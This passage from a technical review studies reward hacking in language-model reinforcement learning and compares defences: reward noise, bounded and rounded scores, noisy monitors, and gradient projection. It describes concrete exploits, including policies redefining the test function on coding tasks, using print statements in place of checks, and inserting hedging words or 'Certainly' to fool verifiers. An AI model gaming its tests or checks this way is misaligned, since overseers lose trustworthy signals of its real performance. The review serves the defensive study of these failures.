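$$\Delta_j = \|w\|\,|\cos\phi_j|$$

where $\phi_j$ is the angle between $w$ and $h_j-\bar h$. The value is largest when a response differs from its group only in the way that the reward model rewards. If the reward model has firmly learned to reward length, a response that stands out only for its length gets a high multiplier.

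An exploit can also withstand small changes better than honest work does. Suppose a disturbance to the policy's weights has a 5% chance of spoiling each step of a calculation, and the same chance of spoiling an opening phrase that fools the verifier. A ten-step solution then survives 60% of the time, while the phrase survives 95% of the time. In the earlier example, where the exploit earns 1 and honest work averages 0.6, averaging over such disturbances would lower the rewards to 0.95 and 0.36, so the exploit's lead would grow from 0.4 to 0.59.

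A small gradient doesn't guarantee honest behaviour either. In the earlier policy with two options, the gradient is $p(1-p)(r_e-r_h)$, which is zero both when the policy always uses the exploit and when it never does. Penalizing the squared gradient can stop a rare exploit from spreading, but with a reward gap of 0.4, $\gamma$ must be above about 13. At $\gamma=20$, the exploit would stall at about 8% of responses. A correct method that started out equally rare, with the same reward advantage, would stall there too.

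Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could cause reward hacking if a proxy had flat but incorrect maxima, but say they know of no such proxy. The verifier that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" seems to be one, since the gradient was zero once every response contained the word.

Broad exploits had little chance to appear in these experiments. Ono and colleagues limited responses to 53 or 63 tokens, and Ackermann and colleagues limited them to 106 in RLHF, so policies could gain little by writing longer responses. Some habits may still have survived. In one example from Ono and colleagues, the SignCert-PO policy's summary is coherent and scores far better than the others, but it ends with a request for advice and help. The summaries from Dr. GRPO and two of the other defences contain similar pleas, and the human-written one doesn't.

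### Does reward noise lead to flat regions?

Blanc and colleagues and Damian and colleagues proved that target noise steers a network toward flat solutions, but their proofs assume a fixed dataset. A policy's data change as it learns, so the proofs don't directly apply to reward noise. The experiments described so far don't settle whether reward noise steers a policy toward flat solutions, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't test reward noise and the ReDit experiments didn't measure flatness.

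Even if reward noise steers policies toward flat regions, it might not discourage exploits. In the policy with two options, the noise adds variance proportional to $p(1-p)$ to each update, so it disturbs the weights least when the policy almost always uses the exploit or almost never does. Settling where the noise is weakest would therefore not favour honest work over the exploit. Researchers could test for a benefit by training policies with and without reward noise and comparing their sharpness and gold rewards at the same proxy reward.

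## Bounding and rounding the score

Developers can also change the score by a fixed rule, either capping it or rounding it so that nearly equal scores become equal. Capping limits what a policy gains from a score that is far too high, while rounding removes small differences that are unrelated to quality. Random noise also reduces the effect of small differences, but it doesn't cap large errors.

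### What a few enormous errors can do

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a > 0$. Extreme values are rare, but not rare enough for the penalty to prevent them.

The proof constructs a policy that hardly differs from the reference model. Let $q(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference model scores above $t$. The new policy raises this probability to $c/t$ and leaves the relative odds unchanged among responses above $t$ and among those below it. Its average reward rises by about $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of its responses now scores at least $t$. The KL divergence from the reference model is roughly

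$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as $t$ increases, while the gain in reward stays. For $c = 10$:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | KL if $q(t)=t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | KL if $q(t)=e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

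None of this gain needs to come from better responses. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the reference model has almost the same average quality as that model, so nearly all the extra reward comes from errors. Selecting only responses that score above a cutoff can also fail to improve quality. If errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail, the average quality of the selected responses eventually returns to its level before selection as the cutoff rises.

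If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more often increase the reward and the KL divergence together.

### Tails in real reward models

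Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used the models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

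Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the Llama model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. At the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the Llama model's ordinary responses. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

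Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they attacked a reward model's weaknesses, training with a KL penalty produced heavier tails, and the gold reward rose and then fell. They propose penalizing the Rényi divergence instead, which at order 2 is

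$$\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This measure gives more weight to responses that the policy has made far more likely. In the heavy-tailed example above, it rises from 11.5 to 16.1 between the two thresholds, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Limiting this measure therefore restricts the gain from rare, enormous errors without changing the score.

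If ordinary reward models have light tails, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured probably has another cause. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to reward errors that depend on a response's quality, since the features that earn undeserved reward may also make the response worse. Their theorem is therefore a reason to bound rewards as a precaution, but it probably doesn't explain most observed overoptimization.

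### What a bound changes

Zero-mean noise leaves a heavy tail in place, since it doesn't change any response's average score. If every score instead lies between 0 and 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}}$$

A policy with a KL divergence of 0.0024 can then gain at most 0.035.

The bound has to apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the policy's average reward doesn't help. Once the average is high, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the policy does best by reducing its KL divergence from the reference model, and true quality returns to that model's level.

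Bounding each score can also change which behaviour earns more on average. Suppose honest work always scores 1 point above a reference response, while an attempted exploit scores 20 points above the reference a tenth of the time and 1 point below it otherwise. The exploit averages 1.1 points above the reference, so it beats honest work. Passing these differences through the logistic function $\sigma$ changes the averages to 0.34 for the exploit and 0.73 for honest work.

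An exploit that scored 20 every time would still earn more than honest work, with a reward of 1 against 0.73, but the KL penalty would limit it far more effectively. At a penalty strength of 0.04, the raw scores multiply the odds of the exploit relative to honest work by $e^{475}$, while the bounded scores multiply them by about 830.

Bounds do harm when extreme rewards are correct. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, and if the agent's rewards were capped, the size of its gains and losses beyond the caps would not affect its reward.

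### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the logistic function in a method called Preference As Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the model that the policy started from writes one or more reference responses. The reward is

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over the references if there are several. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that raters would prefer the policy's response to the reference. Smoothed preference labels also compress large score gaps, but only for pairs in the training data, whereas PAR bounds the reward for any response.

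The slope of the logistic function is steepest at zero, where the policy starts, and decreases as the score rises. Raising a response from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to its reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 points adds only 0.011.

Fu and colleagues favor this shape because very large rewards destabilize the extra model that supplies PPO's baseline, and because high scores are less trustworthy. When they compared the reward model's preference probabilities with the judgements of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, the two agreed fairly well up to about 0.8. Beyond that, the win rate dropped while the reward model's probabilities kept rising. The logistic function still has 64% of its maximum slope at 0.8, so PAR weakens the incentive to push scores past that point but doesn't remove it.

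They also prove that using the probability $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward gives the same average gradient as a random reward that equals 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, but with less variance. The proof compares only rewards with the same average, so it favours the deterministic reward over the random one but doesn't show that the logistic function is the best shape.

#### Comparison with other shapes

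Fu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 judged the policies' answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, against those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates are adjusted for length, and 50% means no improvement.

| Reward | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
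| Logarithm of the logistic function | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Reward model with averaged weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

By the end of training, the policy trained on raw scores had collapsed. In a similar run, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with one to Las Vegas, and the policy praised Caribbean beaches at length instead. PAR avoided such a collapse but, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, it didn't raise the best result. It benefits developers by giving them more time to stop training before performance falls. In the abstract of the January 2026 version, Fu and colleagues claim a lead of at least 5 percentage points over competing methods, but the lead over the runner-up here is 3.8 points.

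Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running mean, so they rose along with the policy's scores. PAR instead measures every score against reference responses from a fixed model. One reference response was enough, but using $\sigma(r)$ with no reference worked much worse. The overall level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so without a reference the policy could start anywhere on the sigmoid curve.

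Where the function is steepest also matters. Fu and colleagues tried $\sigma(3(x-3))$, where $x$ is the lead over the reference. This function is bounded too, but it is almost flat at zero and steepest at a lead of 3, where the reward model gives the response a 95% probability of being preferred to the reference. The policy improved more slowly at first and hacked the reward later.

When Fu and colleagues extended training to two passes, the win rate stayed high with PAR but fell during the second pass with averaged weights and with rescaling by the minimum and maximum. They expect hacking to appear with any of these methods if training continues long enough.

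#### Under GRPO

PAR is less useful under GRPO, because group standardization already bounds the advantages. In a group of four, no advantage can exceed 1.73, however large the score. Standardization can also undo the flattening of PAR's reward at high scores. Two responses that score 5 and 6 points above the reference receive PAR rewards of 0.993 and 0.998, but in a group of two their advantages are still −1 and +1.

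The experiments partly fit this. With Llama-3.1-8B under GRPO, the win rate for raw scores fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept rising. PAR showed the same divergence, but its win rate ended near 62%. DPO reached about 74%. With PPO on the same model, raw scores led to reward hacking and then collapse, while training with PAR remained steady.

### Different scores for equally good answers

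Under PAR, any small increase in the score still raises the reward slightly. A simpler option is to give a fixed reward whenever the response beats the reference. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that discrete rewards worked better than continuous ones in training a companion chatbot, and delayed the start of reward hacking. Its reward model estimated the probability that a response would beat a reference answer.

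Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that discarding detail in the score helps because much of that detail is spurious. They used two reward models to score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally correct answers because several players won a title that year.

| Answer | Title won | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
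| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won their title together, yet Skywork scores them 6.5 points apart. It also scores Farah, a champion, below Sock.

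GRPO turns such gaps into full-sized updates. If a group consists of the first four answers, all correct, Skywork's scores give them advantages of +0.93, +0.86, −0.27 and −1.52, so the policy learns to prefer some correct answers to others. That does little harm here, but the same mechanism can teach the policy a style unrelated to correctness.

Viswanathan and colleagues measure the problem with two quantities. Let $u$ be the true quality of a response, and treat score gaps of up to $\epsilon$ as ties:

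- Discriminative ability is the probability that $r(a) > r(b)+\epsilon$, given that $u(a) > u(b)$.
- Specificity is the probability that $|r(a)-r(b)| \le \epsilon$, given that $u(a)=u(b)$.

Oversensitivity here means low specificity. In the Wimbledon example with $\epsilon = 3$, Skywork has a discriminative ability of 83.3% but a specificity of only 25%.

A reward model can rank every better response above every worse one and still be oversensitive. Suppose quality has two levels, 1 point apart, and every score contains an error spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5. Scores from the two levels never overlap, but two equally good responses almost never get the same score. Treating scores within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of each other as tied creates some ties but reduces discriminative ability, and the average of the two measures never exceeds 5/6. Rounding each score to the nearer level makes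 both measures perfect.

This argument assumes that errors are smaller than real differences in quality. If an exploit raised a bad response's score by 2 points, the response would still be at the top after rounding.

### Using dropout to decide what counts as a tie

Real reward models don't reveal where one level of quality ends and the next begins. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate this separately for each group of responses with a technique called Monte Carlo dropout:

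1. The reward model scores each response four more times, with a random 2% of its units switched off each time.
2. The spread of these scores serves as an estimate of how uncertain the original score is.
3. Treating the scores as normally distributed, the method computes the probability that two responses' scores differ by less than a set amount $\Delta$.
4. It groups responses so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in a group.
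5. The reward for each response is its group's rank, such as 0, 1 or 2.

This method uses randomness to estimate how far to trust each score, then applies a fixed rule to determine the reward. Tied responses therefore receive exactly the same reward, which they wouldn't under ReDit, because it adds a random number to each score.

The thresholds in the experiments, however, were 0.6 and 0.8. Because these are above one half, two responses can tie only if their scores are less than $\Delta$ apart, and greater uncertainty makes a tie less likely, which one might not expect. For example, Djokovic and Hsieh are 6.9 points apart, and the Skywork settings are $\Delta=10$ and a threshold of 0.8. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the probability is 0.86 and they tie. If it is 4, the probability is 0.71 and they don't. A fixed tolerance without dropout might therefore work about as well.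 The benchmark comparison didn't include a fixed tolerance, but taking 3, 8 or 12 dropout samples instead of 4 made almost no difference.

Rounding can also widen a gap that it doesn't remove. If the uncertainties are small, the first three Wimbledon answers tie and Cabal's falls alone into a lower group. The advantages become +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for Cabal's, which is correct but receives a stronger penalty than before.

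On a benchmark of prompts with several right answers, clustering raised specificity for all four reward models tested and lowered discriminative ability:

| Reward model | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% | 52.5% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% | 50.4% | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| GRM | 41.4% | 78.5% | 97.0% | 82.6% |
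| ArmoRM | 35.4% | 56.0% | 93.3% | 85.4% |

Averaging the four dropout scores without clustering them didn't raise the specificity of any of these models, and it lowered GRM's from 41.4% to 32.0%. The improvement therefore came from the ties that clustering creates, not from the random scores.

### Training on rounded scores

Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw to see whether a policy exploits small spurious differences. In most of its training pairs, the preferred response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, the two responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These flawed pairs made up 10% of the data in one version and 20% in another.

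The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned to follow instructions better, then got worse at it as training continued. With 20% flawed pairs, it eventually inserted "possibly" throughout its answer to a riddle. Training on the clustered scores led to fewer hedging words and preserved the policy's ability to follow instructions.

Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when 10% of the pairs were flawed but failed badly when 20% were, probably because clipping shrinks the largest score differences, which here reflected correctness, and leaves the small ones caused by hedging intact. Clustering shrinks the small differences and keeps the large ones, so rounding suits a reward model that makes many small errors, while bounding suits one that makes a few enormous errors.

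The researchers also trained the same policy with the four existing reward models, on a mixture of mathematics, instruction-following and everyday prompts. They used two KL penalties and three tests, which gave 24 comparisons with three runs each. Clustering beat raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of these, and the researchers counted none of the other 14 as a significant loss. With GRM and the weaker penalty, for instance, accuracy on MATH was 39.5% with raw scores and 45.9% with clustered scores, but the untrained model scored 47.2%.

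The absence of significant losses doesn't rule out large drops in accuracy. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on MATH fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run began answering the examples in its prompt instead of the question. The three runs varied so much that this drop was not statistically significant. Viswanathan and colleagues note that policies trained on raw scores failed in the same way, so clustering may not have caused the failure.

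### The signal that is lost

Bounding and rounding both discard information that may be correct. Under PAR, an answer that deserves a score 6 points above the reference receives only 0.004 more reward than one that deserves 5. With clustering, a good answer and a better one may receive the same reward, and when every answer in a group ties, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that this could slow learning and lower the best performance a policy reaches.

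The benchmark gives some idea of how much useful detail clustering removes. With Skywork V1's raw scores, every right answer outscored every wrong one on 99.0% of prompts. With clustered scores, that share fell to 74.5%, because some right answers now tied with wrong ones.

This loss matters most when the raw reward was working well. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, they saw no lasting reward hacking, and the policy trained on raw scores finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of about 84% compared with 81% for PAR.

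## Whether noise prevents exploitation or only delays it

A remedy can prevent a policy from learning an exploit or only delay that learning. Comparing two runs at the same training step can't distinguish these cases, because anything that slows learning looks protective if training stops soon enough.

### Two speeds on one curve

The rise-and-fall curve of the gold score shows how large the illusion can be. Let $u$ be the policy's distance from the initial policy (the square root of the KL divergence) divided by its distance at the peak. The formula then simplifies to

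$$\frac{R}{R_{\text{peak}}} = u\,(1-\log u)$$

Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $u$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose an ordinary run peaks at step 300, and a noisy run follows the same curve at half the speed. The table gives each run's gold score as a fraction of the peak score. A negative score means the policy is worse than before training.

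| Step | Ordinary run | Half-speed run |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 600 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 900 | −0.30 | 0.89 |
| 1,200 | −1.55 | 0.61 |

Researchers who stopped both runs at step 600 would conclude that the noise had greatly improved the policy, although it had only slowed the run. Stopping the ordinary run at step 300 would have produced an equally good policy with half the training.

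### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares gold rewards after equal amounts of optimization. KL divergence is one measure of optimization, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different methods, since some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. Reward noise causes such changes, so a noisy run can look worse than it is when runs are compared at equal KL divergence. Comparing runs at equal proxy reward avoids this problem but fails late in training, when the gold reward can fall a long way while the proxy reward barely changes. It makes sense to use both measures and also compare the highest gold reward each run reaches.

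The remedy should also beat simpler ways of restraining the policy, such as a stronger KL penalty or a lower learning rate. The lower learning rate is the closest match to noise, because it slows the policy without adding variance. Early stopping needs no extra runs, because it keeps the best checkpoint of the untreated run, but it does need occasional gold measurements, like those Yang and colleagues took every 20 steps.

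Developers with no gold measurement can get some guidance from theory. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of training, that the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of preference comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit. Ten times as much preference data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The rule helps developers adjust a stopping point that already works, but it can't supply the first one, because they don't know $p$.

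A test also needs several runs per setting, continued well past the point where untreated runs start to hack. If a remedy still let half of all runs end in hacking, a set of three runs would show no hacking one time in eight. Each of the coding runs by Plesner and colleagues took about 64 GPU-hours, so five runs each of an untreated policy, a noisy one and the two slower alternatives would take about 1,280 GPU-hours.

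Finally, an experiment can show that a remedy prevents exploitation only if the policy hacks without it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a policy on real unit tests that accept some wrong programs, and the share of reward going to such programs stayed flat throughout training, so any remedy would have appeared to prevent exploitation. Gupta and Joshi add that researchers should report both the best and the final checkpoint, and test more than one family of models.

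### Dropout and plain noise by this standard

Rubric dropout comes closest to passing. Yang and colleagues extended their largest runs to two passes through the data, and the gap between the runs with and without dropout persisted. They also compared the runs at equal over-crediting, meaning the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects:

| Task | Over-crediting | Gold score, no dropout | Gold score, 50% dropped |
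|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 40% | 28.5% | 31.3% |
| Science | 35% | 50.8% | 52.5% |

At the same degree of exploitation, the gain on science is 1.7 points, compared with 7 points when Yang and colleagues matched the runs by training step. Most of the 7-point gain therefore seems to come from delaying exploitation. On medicine, the gain is 2.8 points, no smaller than at equal steps. But 1.7 and 2.8 points are both less than the 3.1-point difference Yang and colleagues once saw between two runs with identical settings.

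All three of the largest science runs peaked near step 200, whereas a run training at half speed would peak twice as late. Dropout therefore didn't simply slow training from the start, although it may have slowed the decline after the peak. A run with a lower learning rate after step 200 would help settle this, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

Dropout also kept the policy's outputs more varied. Entropy, a measure of this variety, averaged 0.347 on science with dropout and 0.295 without. This is weak evidence of protection, because a policy that has learned less usually keeps more of its variety. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign of healthy training.

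Experiments with flipped verdicts, such as those in *Rate or Fate?*, included no known exploit, so they can't show whether noise prevents exploitation or only delays it. Plesner and colleagues' runs with Llama-3.1-8B could easily be mistaken for evidence that noise protects against it. Without noise, the policy peaked at 65.8% and ended at 50.5%. With 10% of groups inverted, it peaked at 65.1% and ended at 54.2%. The noisy policy finished 3.7 points higher, but that difference comes from one run, and stopping the noiseless run at its peak would have given a score more than 11 points higher still. The decline may not have involved reward hacking either, since the held-out problems used the same kind of unit tests as training.

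### Monitors with errors added on purpose

*Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compares several defences in an environment where policies trained without one reliably hack. Qwen3-4B wrote programs to solve medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. A correct program earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. The environment checked each program by calling a function named in the prompt, but the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The prompt didn't mention this loophole.

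Before training, the policy hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of responses. Every untreated run discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the policies hacked on 79% of test problems. The researchers tried three defences, with three runs per setting:

- **Penalty:** a monitor flags suspected hacks, and each flagged response loses 3 points.
- **Screening:** flagged responses don't contribute to the update.
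- **Inoculation prompting:** during training, the prompt encourages exploiting the environment. The researchers remove this instruction at test time, in the hope that the hacking goes with it.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both resulting policies also solved more problems than a policy trained without the loophole. Inoculation prompting gave only partial protection, and its results varied widely between runs.

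The researchers then flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels at random, which lowered its accuracy to 90% or 70%. Average rewards give a prediction for this experiment. Suppose the monitor has accuracy $a$ on hacks and honest programs alike, the penalty is $c$, and honest programs succeed with probability $s$. A hack earns $3.5-ac$ on average, and an honest attempt earns $0.5+3s-(1-a)c$. Honest work therefore earns more when

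$$(2a-1)\,c > 3\,(1-s)$$

The policy initially solved about 20% of the training problems, so the right side starts at 2.4. With $c=3$, the left side is 3 for a perfect monitor, 2.4 at 90% accuracy and 1.2 at 70%. The 90% monitor should produce a tie, and with the 70% monitor hacking should still have the higher expected reward. At 50% accuracy the penalty would be pure noise, so making it larger would not help.

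One of the three penalty runs with the 90% monitor learned to hack, and hacking averaged 15% across the three. No other penalty run, at any monitor accuracy, ended with more than 20% hacking, so the 70% monitor did better than predicted. That monitor may only have delayed hacking, because it halves a hack's initial lead in average reward compared with no monitor, its penalties add a lot of noise, and training lasted only 200 steps. With three runs per setting, the difference between the monitors could also be chance.

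The researchers suggest raising the penalty to 4, which would make honest work score higher than exploitation with the 90% monitor. It would also increase the punishment for wrongly flagged programs, and such mistakes had already hurt solving ability. Across runs, the final share of problems solved correlated with monitor accuracy at 0.75 under penalties and 0.83 under screening. A policy can thus tolerate considerable noise in a corrective signal, but the noise itself showed no benefit.

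The kind of errors a monitor makes can matter more than the number. A classifier that read the policy's internal activations was 80% accurate during training, and penalties based on it eliminated hacking. A language model judge was about 50% accurate, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks, and penalties based on it still gave some protection. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs. In one of the failed runs, the policy's responses grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at detecting hacks in long responses.

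Laboratories have used related methods that target hacking directly and don't depend on making the reward random. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic found that inoculation prompting and penalties from an accurate monitor each limited how far reward hacking led to other misbehaviour in a large model. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes language model judges as common in production monitoring.

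### Hacking that retreats and returns

Even a clear fall in hacking during a run may be temporary. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems and let the policies rewrite the test function. In the first 10 steps or so, many responses rewrote the tests but still failed, because they added checks that their own programs couldn't pass. The policies then went back to trying to solve the problems. After about step 25, they began hacking again, this time successfully, by using print statements instead of checks. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. A 20-step test of a remedy would have shown a decline in hacking even if the remedy did nothing.

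Hacking returned because honest solutions received too little reward. Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could count in each update, and hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, though Llama did. Wu and Tang didn't test reward noise. Noise that randomly rejects correct programs would make rewards for honest solutions rarer, but it would also reject hacks, so its net effect on when hacking returns is unclear.

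Their own defence lowers a response's reward when the model's internal activations resemble those for descriptions of taking shortcuts. After 200 steps, it had cut the hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama. Longer runs would be needed to tell whether the remaining hacking stays at that level.

### Restricting the direction of updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the directions in which the model's weights can move. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and find the main directions in which its weights changed. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies along 1, 5 or 10 of these directions. On mathematics problems with a loophole, they compare this method with gradient regularization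 and with sharpness-aware minimization, which also favours flat regions. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
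| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Both smoothing methods looked helpful after one pass but had failed completely after two. This shows that the protection can be temporary, though the better results that Ackermann and colleagues reported for gradient regularization on other tasks still stand.

Projection prevented hacking for longer, though it may also only delay it. With 5 or 10 directions, the policy avoided hacking until about step 200. At the batch size that Deng and colleagues list, two passes take about 190 steps, so the last column stops just before step 200. With one direction, the proxy reward still hadn't reached the hacking level after 400 steps. Discarding most of the gradient can also slow learning, and there was no comparison with a lower learning rate. The higher peaks suggest that projection did more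 than slow the policy, but differences of 2 to 4 points are close to what sampling error alone could produce on 1,498 test problems.

### What noise costs

Using noise as a safety measure requires more samples. With 20% of verdicts flipped, estimating the gradient as precisely as without noise takes about 2.8 times as many responses for a problem the policy solves 50% of the time, 5.9 times as many at 10%, and more than 40 times as many at 1%.

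Noise can also make a policy less reliable. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 40% of groups, the share of problems solved on a single attempt peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% without noise. The two policies did equally well with 16 attempts per problem, so the one trained with noise could still find the solutions but did so less consistently.

Noise may also make exploitation harder to see in the training curves. Flipped verdicts reduce an exploit's reward advantage over honest work, so the average reward rises less, and more slowly, when the policy switches to the exploit. Developers who add the noise themselves can also record the original score, as Yang and colleagues did with the full rubric, but that score would still rise more slowly. A slow rise is easier to mistake for honest progress than the sudden jump in Deng and colleagues' ordinary run, where the proxy reward reached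 about 0.9 within 50 steps.
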